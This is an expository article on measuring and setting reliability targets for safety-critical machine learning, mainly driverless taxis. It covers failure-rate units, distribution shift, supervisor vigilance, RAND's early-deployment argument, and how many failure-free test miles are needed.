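# Reliability of safety-critical machine learning, and what narrow deployments do and do not show

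## What reliability means for a system that learns

Safety-critical machine learning is the use of learned software in systems that can kill or injure people when they go wrong. Engineers collect examples of, say, pedestrians or tumours rather than writing rules for recognising them. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model, often many millions of them, until its answers fit the examples. The resulting programs steer taxis, read medical scans and guide underwater robots. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) attributes several deaths to failures of learned systems in Uber's and Tesla's cars. Driverless cars have the largest public record of any of these systems, and the best of them now cause serious harm so rarely that it is hard to measure how often they do.

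Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes a long-standing engineering definition of reliability from the dependability standards: the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Zhao writes about chatbots, and argues that the concept still applies to learned systems but that reliability becomes much harder to model. To apply the definition, someone has to specify what the item must do, for how long, and under what conditions.

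### A fleet of a thousand cars

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless taxis in one city. Each car covers 100 miles a day at an average of 20 miles an hour, in trips of five miles, and its software picks a new path ten times a second. Once every million miles, one of the cars injures someone in a crash. (The fleet is hypothetical and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy.)

A *failure* is any event in which a car does something that causes harm or could have caused it. Because this definition is broad, anyone reporting a count of failures has to say which harms it includes. The count here includes only crashes that injure someone. *Exposure* is the amount of use, measured in miles, hours or trips, and the *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by exposure. Here the rate is one per million miles.

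*Severity* is how bad the harm is, and each grade of severity has its own rate. A fleet might dent a bumper every 100,000 miles and kill someone every 200 million, and its operator could truthfully quote either figure. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, also grades crashes by severity. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash that kills someone or sends someone to hospital, and until the middle of the next month to report one that causes only property damage of more than $1,000.

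The *operating domain* (the standards call it the operational design domain) is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which the cars are approved to drive. If the taxis may drive only on city streets in dry weather, the million-mile figure applies only to those conditions and not to, for example, a motorway in fog.

Engineers often count reliability in *nines*. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, so each extra nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. For a small failure rate *p* the number of nines is −log₁₀ *p*, which need not be a whole number. The trouble is that *p* has a unit. Here is the one fleet, with its one injury crash per million miles, in five units:

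| Unit of exposure | Units per injury crash | Failure rate per unit | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision (ten a second) | 1.8 billion | 0.00000000056 | 9.3 |
| Mile | 1 million | 0.000001 | 6.0 |
| Trip | 200,000 | 0.000005 | 5.3 |
| Hour of driving | 50,000 | 0.00002 | 4.7 |
| Car-year | 27 | 0.037 | 1.4 |

Every row describes the same fleet, which drives 100,000 miles a day and injures someone about every ten days. "Nine nines" and "fewer than two nines" are both correct descriptions of its reliability, so a number of nines is close to meaningless without a unit.

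The conversions are also less straightforward than they look in the table. Converting miles to hours required an average speed. If the company moves its taxis to motorways at 60 miles an hour and they still crash once per million miles, the rate per mile stays the same but the rate per hour triples. Zhao warns that rates per trip, per mile and per hour are not interchangeable, and that the statistical assumptions behind each must be justified separately. The per-decision figure makes the system look most reliable and is probably the least useful, because ten consecutive decisions are based on almost the same scene and so are nothing like ten independent trials.

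The right unit for reliability depends on how the system works. A nuclear reactor's protection system acts only when needed, so its requirement is a probability of failure per demand. Aircraft flight control works continuously, so its requirement is a failure rate per hour. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives both examples. Driving is mostly continuous, so most published figures use miles or hours.

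With a steady failure rate λ, the chance of covering *m* miles with no failure is e^(−λ*m*). One taxi, driving 36,500 miles a year, has about a 96% chance of finishing the year without an injury crash. The whole fleet has practically no chance of doing so, since its expected number of injury crashes is 36 or 37. A rider and a city government can therefore reasonably worry about different numbers for the same software.

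### Stopping in the road

Reliability concerns doing the task, and safety concerns not causing harm. Dong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that classifies traffic lights. They treat labeling a red light green as a safety-critical error and every other mistake as a matter of performance. That division works when the classifier is tested on its own, but on a road, a car that mistakes a green light for red and brakes hard may get hit from behind. Whether an error is dangerous depends on how the rest of the car and the surrounding traffic respond.

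Stopping is the hard case because a driverless car usually stops when it cannot determine what else to do. A taxi that stops operating in a traffic jam has failed its passenger but put few people in danger, since everything around it is also standing still. This happened to Waymo's cars in the holiday gridlock that Clark (2026) describes in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*.

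The same behaviour can be dangerous on a fast road. More than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan after what police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. Every car that stopped in a live lane would therefore appear in a count of events that could have caused harm, but not in a count of injuries.

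A third possibility is that a car harms people it never touches. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars froze at dark traffic lights instead of treating them as all-way stops. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, and counts a car as involved if it contributed to somebody else's impact. That definition would cover a taxi whose sudden stop led to a pile-up, but not one that held up an ambulance, even if the delay harmed the patient.

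### What a failure probability means for deterministic software

Hardware wears out unpredictably. A brake sensor may corrode in one taxi but not in the next, and engineers call this *random* failure. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines systematic failure as failure tied deterministically to a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar can remove. Software failures are systematic. Replacing a taxi's computer does not fix them, because the new computer runs the same program, as does every other taxi in the fleet.

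Statistics applies to software even when a program gives the same output every time it receives the same input. Such a program either works on a given input or doesn't, but it is uncertain when an input that triggers a failure will arrive, because inputs come from the world. For this reason, *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a commentary on the main international standard for electronic safety systems, rejects the inference that determinism rules out statistics, and Littlewood calls the random/systematic terminology very misleading.

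Suppose the taxis' software has exactly one flaw: it always misses a stop sign that a certain kind of branch half covers. A taxi meets such a sign, with another car crossing, once every million miles. The software contains no dice, and yet the fleet has a perfectly good failure rate of one per million miles. In general,

*p* = Σ P(*x*) · F(*x*),

where the sum runs over every situation *x* the car might meet, P(*x*) is how often that situation comes up, and F(*x*) is 1 if the software fails in it and 0 if it copes. All the randomness sits in P. If a program does use random numbers internally, one can treat the random seed as one more part of the input, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does, and the formula still holds.

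The formula also shows why a single video of a taxi running a stop sign is weak evidence about the taxi's overall reliability. The video shows that F equals 1 in at least one situation, but not how probable that situation is under P.

Some engineers are uncomfortable with software failure probabilities. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that predictions from development data, such as program structure or the rate at which testers find defects, did not deserve confidence. This seems right, but the objection applies to estimating *p* from how the program was developed. Engineers can instead run the program under realistic conditions and count failures. The same work notes that IEC 61508 recommends such tests but acknowledges that extremely low failure rates are hard to demonstrate this way.

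### What learning adds to the difficulty

Everything so far applies to software that a person wrote. Engineers assure ordinary safety software by checking each stage of the work against a specification, a complete statement of what the program must do. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that such a statement exists. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) discusses what a specification for recognising a pedestrian would look like. Nobody has one, because no list of rules covers every pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs, people in costume and people carrying a mattress.

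*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem et al., 2023) gives two reasons for using machine learning in a safety-critical application, one of which is that nobody can program the function by hand. A task that needs learning for this reason has no specification, and a more careful team could not supply one.

Training data cannot stand in for a specification, because it covers only its own examples, while a specification also covers cases nobody has seen yet, possibly infinitely many. Training data also tends to include few dangerous situations, which matter most, because they are rare in the ordinary driving from which the data is collected.

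Code review reveals less about a neural network than about hand-written software. A reviewer can follow a hand-written braking routine line by line and check whether each condition is right. The code for a neural network, the kind of model that typically handles a car's vision, is a long series of correct multiplications and additions, and whatever the model has learned about pedestrians is spread across its numerical parameters. The usual measures of test thoroughness are also less informative. Testers of safety software often have to show that their tests run every statement and branch, but a network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph can exercise nearly all the code and show almost nothing about the network's reliability. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an assessment in which about 40% of software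 safety methods did not apply to machine-learning models.

Mathematical proof is the other traditional way to establish reliability. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) notes that formally verifying a deep network is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger. The survey also considers it infeasible to test an operating domain completely when the inputs are images or video. It mentions partial remedies, such as specifying what the training data must cover, or splitting a large learned component into smaller ones with narrower jobs.

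That leaves testing on examples, and test accuracy holds only for inputs like those in the test. Suppose the taxis' model misreads one traffic light in a million in clear weather and one in 10,000 in snow. On a test set where one image in a thousand shows snow, it makes about 1.1 errors per million. In a city where snow is falling during a fifth of the winter's driving, the rate rises to about 21 per million, roughly 19 times as high, though the model is unchanged. This is *distribution shift*, in which the situations a system encounters in use differ, in kind or in frequency, from those in its training and test data. In the formula above, P has changed while F has stayed the same. Distribution shift affects ordinary software too, and Littlewood says that a product's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment. With a learned component, it is harder to tell beforehand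 which changes will matter, because there is no specification of which differences the model should ignore.

Even "the same conditions" is hard to define for a system that learns. Systematic failures recur when their conditions recur, but no two camera images are identical, and Zhao notes that a model may classify two images differently when a person cannot see any difference between them. A taxi may miss the half-hidden stop sign on Monday and obey it on Tuesday because the light has changed. Although the software is deterministic, its failures look random to an observer, and in practice engineers have to describe each kind of situation by how often the system fails in it, not by whether it fails.

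### Who is driving

A crash rate also depends on whether a human was there to catch the system's mistakes. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of automation from 0 (none) to 5.

Levels 1 and 2 are *driver assistance*. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature can handle both at once, but the human must stay fully engaged. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in some circumstances, and the human must take over on request. At Level 4 no human has to be ready to take over while the system is inside its operating domain. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the equivalent international text, gives the example of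 a feature that drives within a geofenced city centre. A Level 5 system would work everywhere. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on one journey. Momentary emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation.

Knowing a system's automation level is not quite enough to tell what a statistic about it measures. NHTSA classes Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems even when a safety operator sits in the car, so "Level 4" miles may include miles with an employee ready to take the wheel. *Supervised driving* means any arrangement in which a human watches the road and is supposed to intervene when needed, whether a company's test driver or the owner of a car with a Level 2 feature. *Driverless operation* means that no human driver is in the car, and the miles driven that way are *rider-only miles*.

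A human supervisor can add several nines to a system's measured reliability. If software makes a potentially injurious mistake every 10,000 miles and a supervisor catches 99 out of every 100, together they injure someone once every million miles, the same rate as the driverless fleet above. Without the supervisor, the rate would be a hundred times higher. Rider-only miles exclude the supervisor's contribution, but not all human help. Waymo's cars can call remote staff when they are stuck, and during the San Francisco blackout, according to GSMinfo, the cars stayed where they were partly because those staff had more calls than they could handle.

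## Setting the target, and why it rises as error rates fall

Someone has to choose an acceptable failure rate before anyone can decide whether the thousand taxis may carry passengers. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that safety has no standard definition, in transport or in general, so whoever sets the target has to choose which harm to count, the unit of exposure, what to compare the system with, and how much better it has to be. The target also changes over time. A rate that is tolerable for ten cars with test drivers is usually not tolerable for 100,000 cars without them, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

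### Which harm, and per what

Aviation has the most explicit targets. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large passenger aircraft, sorts failures by their worst effect. A *catastrophic* failure kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and its average probability should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The limit is one in ten million for a *hazardous* failure, which might seriously injure or kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for a *major* failure, which might injure passengers or overwork the crew.

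The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough estimate that British regulators made in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per ten million hours for all such faults combined. Checking that total directly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is one per billion flight hours.

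So the figure applies to each way of losing the aircraft, and comparing it directly with a crash rate is a mistake. The FAA also says the figure is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates the failure can happen. A single failure must not be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be.

Road deaths are usually measured per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about three deaths per ten million hours, which is 300 times the aviation limit for one catastrophic failure condition but only three times the limit for all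 100 conditions together. Both comparisons are loose because the road figure covers every cause of death, while the aviation limits cover only system faults.

Industrial plants, railways and machinery mostly use the *safety integrity levels* (SILs) of the IEC 61508 standard. A SIL applies to one safety function, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure gets too high. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the ranges for functions that act only on demand. A manual from Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, gives the hourly scale for functions that must act more than once a year.

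| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two scales roughly agree. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so a valve that has to act once a year and fails one time in 100,000 causes harm about once in a billion hours.

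Engineers choose a level by starting from how often the harm can be tolerated. If the pressure in a tank surges every two years and the owner will accept a burst tank once in 5,000 years, the valve may fail on at most one surge in 2,500, which puts it in SIL 3. IEC 61508's ranges do not supply the tolerable rate of burst tanks that this calculation needs.

### Compared with what, and by how much

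The obvious comparison for a driverless car is a human driver, but the target depends on which human driver. The national average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car that only matches it drives worse than most sober, attentive people. The average also includes driving on motorways, in old cars and in bad weather, which a city taxi fleet may never do.

The margin matters as much as the benchmark. Proposals range from 10% safer than the average driver to 90% safer. In the units of the previous section, a 10% improvement adds about a twentieth of a nine and a 90% improvement adds a whole one. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that people have little tolerance for machines' mistakes, and that some think automated cars should be almost perfect before they can be sold.

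The taxi fleet drives 36.5 million miles a year. At the national death rate for early 2026, it would kill someone about every two years and eight months. If the city required half that rate, the limit would be one death every five years and four months. An official watching the fleet for a year would most likely see no deaths at either rate, and proving that the cars meet the stricter one takes hundreds of millions of miles.

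### Rules for accepting the risk that is left

Regulators and engineers have several general rules for deciding when a remaining risk is acceptable, and the rules can disagree about the same car.

The British safety rule *as low as reasonably practicable* requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Say an extra sensor costs $2,000 per taxi per year and would prevent half of the fleet's 36 or 37 annual injury crashes. At about $110,000 per crash prevented, the operator should fit it. If the cars were already a hundred times safer, the same sensor would cost about $11 million per crash prevented, and the operator could reasonably refuse.

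French railways have used the rule *at least as good as what exists*, under which a new system must be, overall, no more dangerous than a comparable system already in service. The target therefore rises as safer systems enter service. The first driverless taxis have to match human drivers, but on a strict reading a second company's taxis have to match the first company's. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises a different worry, that manufacturers might make their cars only as safe as the rule requires.

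In 2017, a German government ethics commission adopted *positive risk balance* for automated driving, which requires the cars to cause less total harm than human drivers do. A car can therefore pass even if it harms some people whom a human driver would not have harmed.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk*. A risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the circumstances. This is the vaguest of the rules, but it lets a regulator object to a single behaviour even if the car's average safety record is excellent.

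These criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same cars. Suppose human drivers in a city kill ten people a year, two of them pedestrians at night. Driverless cars replace every human driver and kill six people a year, but four of the six are pedestrians at night. The manufacturer knows of a $1 million software change that would save two of those four every year. The cars meet the criterion of positive risk balance because they kill fewer people overall than human drivers did. They fail on reasonable practicability until the manufacturer makes the change, because $1 million is a low price for saving two lives a year. Whether the risk is unreasonable is a matter of judgement, but the city would have a hard time convincing pedestrians that a known doubling of their risk at night was acceptable.

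### More cars at the same rate

Expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by exposure. Suppose a company runs 1,000 taxis, each driving 100 miles a day, with one injury crash per million miles. It will have 36 or 37 such crashes a year. If it expands to 100,000 taxis and the software stays the same, it will have 3,650 a year, or ten a day. To keep the annual number where it was, the company has to cut the rate to one per 100 million miles, which is two more nines of reliability.

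Aviation has the same problem. The FAA describes an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects during the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. A thousand aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulate 60 million hours, so a failure with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour would be expected 0.06 times. With 10,000 such aircraft, the expected number is 0.6, and the failure no longer fits the FAA's description.

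Fleet growth also changes which fixes are reasonably practicable. A software fix costs about the same to develop for a small fleet as for a large one. If a $5 million fix prevents 1% of injury crashes, it costs about $14 million per crash prevented in the first year with 1,000 taxis and about $140,000 with 100,000. A company could defend leaving the flaw alone in the small fleet but not in the large one.

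People disagree more about whether the total should count at all. If each new taxi replaces a human driver who would have crashed more often, then 3,650 crashes a year may be an improvement. This objection is the basis of the argument for releasing cars early.

### More steps at the same rate

If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *s*, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of finishing it is *sⁿ*. With 100 steps and 99% success at each, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 99% of such tasks, the system needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/100) at each step, or about 99.99%. When failure rates are small, the acceptable failure rate per step is roughly the acceptable failure rate for the whole task divided by the number of steps. If a task becomes ten times longer, the failure rate at each step must therefore fall by a factor of ten to keep the same chance of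 finishing, which means adding a nine to the success rate (from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example). This applies to an AI agent working through a long computing job as much as to a machine on an assembly line.

The British regulators likewise divided one in ten million among 100 failure conditions. If they had assumed 1,000 conditions, the limit for each would have been one in ten billion. The FAA says it first attached probabilities to system failures in 1982 to make sure that adding more safety-critical systems to aircraft would not make catastrophic accidents more likely.

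The chain calculation is too strict when a system can recover from errors. A taxi's software replaces its planned path every tenth of a second, so most bad paths do no harm. A 15-minute trip contains 9,000 of these path decisions, and if any one bad decision ruined the trip, a 99.99% success rate would require about one error per 90 million decisions. In the 100-step task, a check that caught and repaired nine errors in ten would relax the requirement from one error in 10,000 steps to one in 1,000. Clustered errors, with several in one task and none in most others, also ruin fewer tasks than the same number spread evenly.

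### Supervisors who stop watching

A human supervisor is a check of this kind, assumed in the previous section to catch 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes. But that share probably falls as the software improves.

If software makes *e* dangerous errors per mile and the supervisor catches a share *c* of them, the number that get through is *e*(1 − *c*) per mile. The catch rates in this table are invented:

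| Dangerous errors | Share caught | Miles per uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 miles | 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 50% | 2,000 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 50% | 20,000 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | none (no supervisor) | 10,000 |

From the first row to the third, the software becomes a thousand times better, but the harm only halves. The second row shows that if attention has already collapsed by the time errors fall to one per 1,000 miles, a hundredfold improvement in the software makes the car five times as dangerous.

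Attention would collapse as errors became rarer because drivers would seldom need to step in. With an error every ten miles, someone driving at 30 miles an hour has to step in every 20 minutes. With one every 10,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has to step in about once a year, without warning, after months in which watching the road made no difference.

Bainbridge (1983) describes this problem in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this,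 because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators who monitor an automated process must stay awake, but they also need manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be clumsy when they have to take over. They also lack a feel for what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that up, but a supervisor who has to act at once can't. Takeovers also need more skill than ordinary operation because they happen when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training.

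Bainbridge's remedies included having operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or practise on simulators, and designing automatic systems to fail in obvious ways. She advised against adding artificial failures to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that develops within seconds, as many road emergencies do. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant.

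*Ironies of Automation* draws on other people's experiments, few of which involved driving, but its argument has held up well. Strauch (2017), a retired US National Transportation Safety Board staff member, found in a review also titled *Ironies of Automation* that the problems remained unresolved decades later, despite much research and many accident investigations. Koopman (2023), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told a congressional subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that features needing driver oversight are a convenience and do not themselves improve safety. He added that cars with poor driver monitoring and badly designed interfaces are prone to injuring and killing people.

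None of this supplies a measured catch rate for the table. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. It allows manufacturers to assume that pilots will correct a failure, but only if the warning is recognisable and the required action does not overload them. This suggests that a similar requirement would be sensible for supervised cars. A manufacturer that counts on the driver should have to show that the driver gets a warning, rather than having to notice the software's mistake unaided, and has time to respond.

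### Taking the supervisor out

Removing the supervisor reduces *c* to zero, so every dangerous error gets through. In the last row of the table, the rate of uncaught errors returns to one per 10,000 miles, the same as when the software was a thousand times worse.

How much the software must improve before it can run without a supervisor depends on what share of its errors the supervisor catches. Replacing a supervisor who catches 99.9% of errors takes a thousandfold improvement, or three more nines, but replacing an inattentive one who catches half takes only a twofold improvement, or 0.3 of a nine. This is a reasonable argument for going driverless sooner, since a bored supervisor may contribute little. But the argument depends on knowing the catch rate, and a company that underestimates it will remove the supervisor before the software can make up for the loss.

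### The argument for not waiting

The opposing view is that a fixed comparison with human drivers is enough, and that raising the requirement leads to more deaths. If the same 100,000 taxis killed people at half the national rate, they would kill about 19 people over the 3.65 billion miles they drive in a year, where human drivers would have killed about 37. Deaths caused by machines would rise from nearly none to 19, but total deaths would fall by nearly 19. Judged by total deaths, more exposure is a reason to deploy sooner.

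The best-known version of the argument is RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared selling automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They found no conditions in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term. In the short term, the 10% policy did better "in nearly all conditions", according to the report as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

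RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US miles after 40 years. They save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on near-perfection, so the cars arrive in 2040. They reach 80% of miles within 30 years and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

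Cars that are 10% safer account for almost none of the difference. Human drivers were killing about 37,000 Americans a year when Kalra and Groves wrote. If such cars drove a tenth of all miles, they would save about 370 people a year, whereas cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of all miles would save more than 26,000. The case for early release therefore rests on the assumption that selling mediocre cars leads to excellent ones much sooner. That may be right, since developers learn from miles driven, but the model can't be used to test it. RAND says that the model doesn't predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve, and users supply those figures. If test fleets and simulation could produce the same improvement a few years later without mass sales, waiting would lead to far fewer extra deaths.

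Kalra accepts that a public backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and thinks the right policy probably lies somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND's own figures suggest that the backlash would have to be severe to reverse the result. If early release either succeeds as in the first scenario or ends automated driving for good with no lives saved, and waiting carries no such risk, the chance of the bad outcome has to exceed about 47% before waiting saves more lives on average. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of the self-driving company Nuro, and says that he had no influence on the report.)

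The 10% margin is more fragile than the conclusion drawn from it. It disappears if more than a tenth of the automated miles are trips nobody would otherwise have driven, and it can also disappear as human driving gets safer. Cars 10% safer than the 2024 average would kill 1.07 people per 100 million miles. That is barely better than the 2025 average of 1.10 and worse than the estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, although half-year and full-year figures are not strictly comparable. A car that met the standard when it was designed could therefore fail it two years later.

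In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts lower net harm as a starting point but argues that it is not enough. A lower total can hide a group of people who are worse off, like the night-time pedestrians above, or a known defect that the manufacturer could have fixed. It seems right to me to treat lower net harm than human drivers as the minimum, and fixing what can be fixed as a separate duty that becomes more demanding as the fleet grows.

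Another objection to any rule with a thin margin is that compliance would be hard to verify. A critic on the blog Driverless Revolution (2017) doubted that anyone credible could say when automated cars had matched human drivers. Kalra raised the same problem, noting that no accepted method existed for telling, before a car was in wide use, whether it had reached a given level of safety. The problem grows as the margin shrinks, because showing that a car kills 10% fewer people per mile than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that it kills half as many.

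## Calculating how much failure-free operation a target needs

A road test of a given length gives the strongest evidence of reliability when no failures occur. Anyone checking a reliability target can therefore start by calculating how much failure-free driving is needed to support it. This is the minimum amount of driving required, and any failure during the test increases it.

### The zero-failure formula

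Let *F* be the probability of a failure in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent. A car completes one mile without a failure with probability 1 − *F*, and *n* miles with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The tester chooses a *confidence level* *C*, usually 95%, and drives until a clean run would have only a 1 − *C* chance of happening if the failure rate were as high as *F*. Setting (1 − *F*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

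*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*).

When *F* is small, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*. At 95% confidence the top line is ln 0.05, or −2.996, so *n* is very nearly 3/*F*. To show that a fleet injures someone at most once per million miles, its operator needs three million miles without an injury. (The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%.)

Because *n* is inversely proportional to *F*, each further nine multiplies the evidence by ten. Here is the cost for the fleet of 1,000 taxis that drives 100,000 miles a day:

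| Target: at most one failure per | Failure-free miles needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 30 days |
| 10 million miles | 30 million | 10 months |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 8 years |
| 1 billion miles | 3 billion | 82 years |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the cars meet the target. That chance also depends on how plausible the target was before the test, which Bayesian methods take into account.

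A system can also meet its target and still fail the test. A fleet whose true failure rate equals the target has a 5% chance of passing. That chance rises to 74% if the rate is ten times lower than the target, and to 95% if it is nearly 60 times lower. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system misses its target.

### Three questions about human drivers

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. They took the US rates for 2013 as the benchmark and asked how many miles it would take, at 95% confidence, to answer three questions:

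| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate at most the human rate, given no failures? | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is the rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

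The 275 million miles in the top row is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, with slightly less rounding. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Estimating the failure rate takes far longer because it requires failures. Chance makes a count of *x* failures vary by roughly √*x*, so at 95% confidence the estimate is accurate to within a fraction 1.96/√*x*. Accuracy to within 20% therefore requires 96 failures. If the cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

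To show an improvement, the tester has to separate two rates that may be close together. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the cars' true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing cars that are no better than human drivers to 5%. The 0.842 gives cars that are 20% safer an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% *power*. Without the 0.842, a test for a 20% improvement needs only 5 billion miles, but cars that are truly 20% safer will fail it half the time.

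Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the distance required, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 215 billion miles to show that cars are 5% safer than human drivers, a distance they call "almost ludicrous". The formula gives about 51 billion miles for the 10% margin in RAND's argument for early release.

The formula is less trustworthy for large improvements because it relies on a bell-curve approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when the expected number of failures is above 30. For cars 90% safer than human drivers, it gives 70 million miles. That can't be right, because showing any improvement takes at least 275 million miles, even with no failures. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles for cars that are 90% safer and 1.8 billion for cars that are 50% safer.

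### When someone dies during the test

A failure doesn't ruin a test, but it lengthens it. With *k* failures in *n* miles, the confidence that the rate is below *F* is one minus the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures at rate *F*. For rare failures that chance is

e^(−*nF*) × (1 + *nF* + (*nF*)²/2 + … + (*nF*)ᵏ/*k*!).

Solving for 95% confidence gives these distances for the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

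| Deaths during the test | Multiple of 1/*F* | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.6 billion |

A company that reaches 275 million miles with one death can claim only 80% confidence that it has met the target, and with two deaths only 58%. The 80% figure matches a rule of thumb described by STAT COE (2013), a US defence testing group, that equipment trials should run for three times the target interval between failures and allow one failure.

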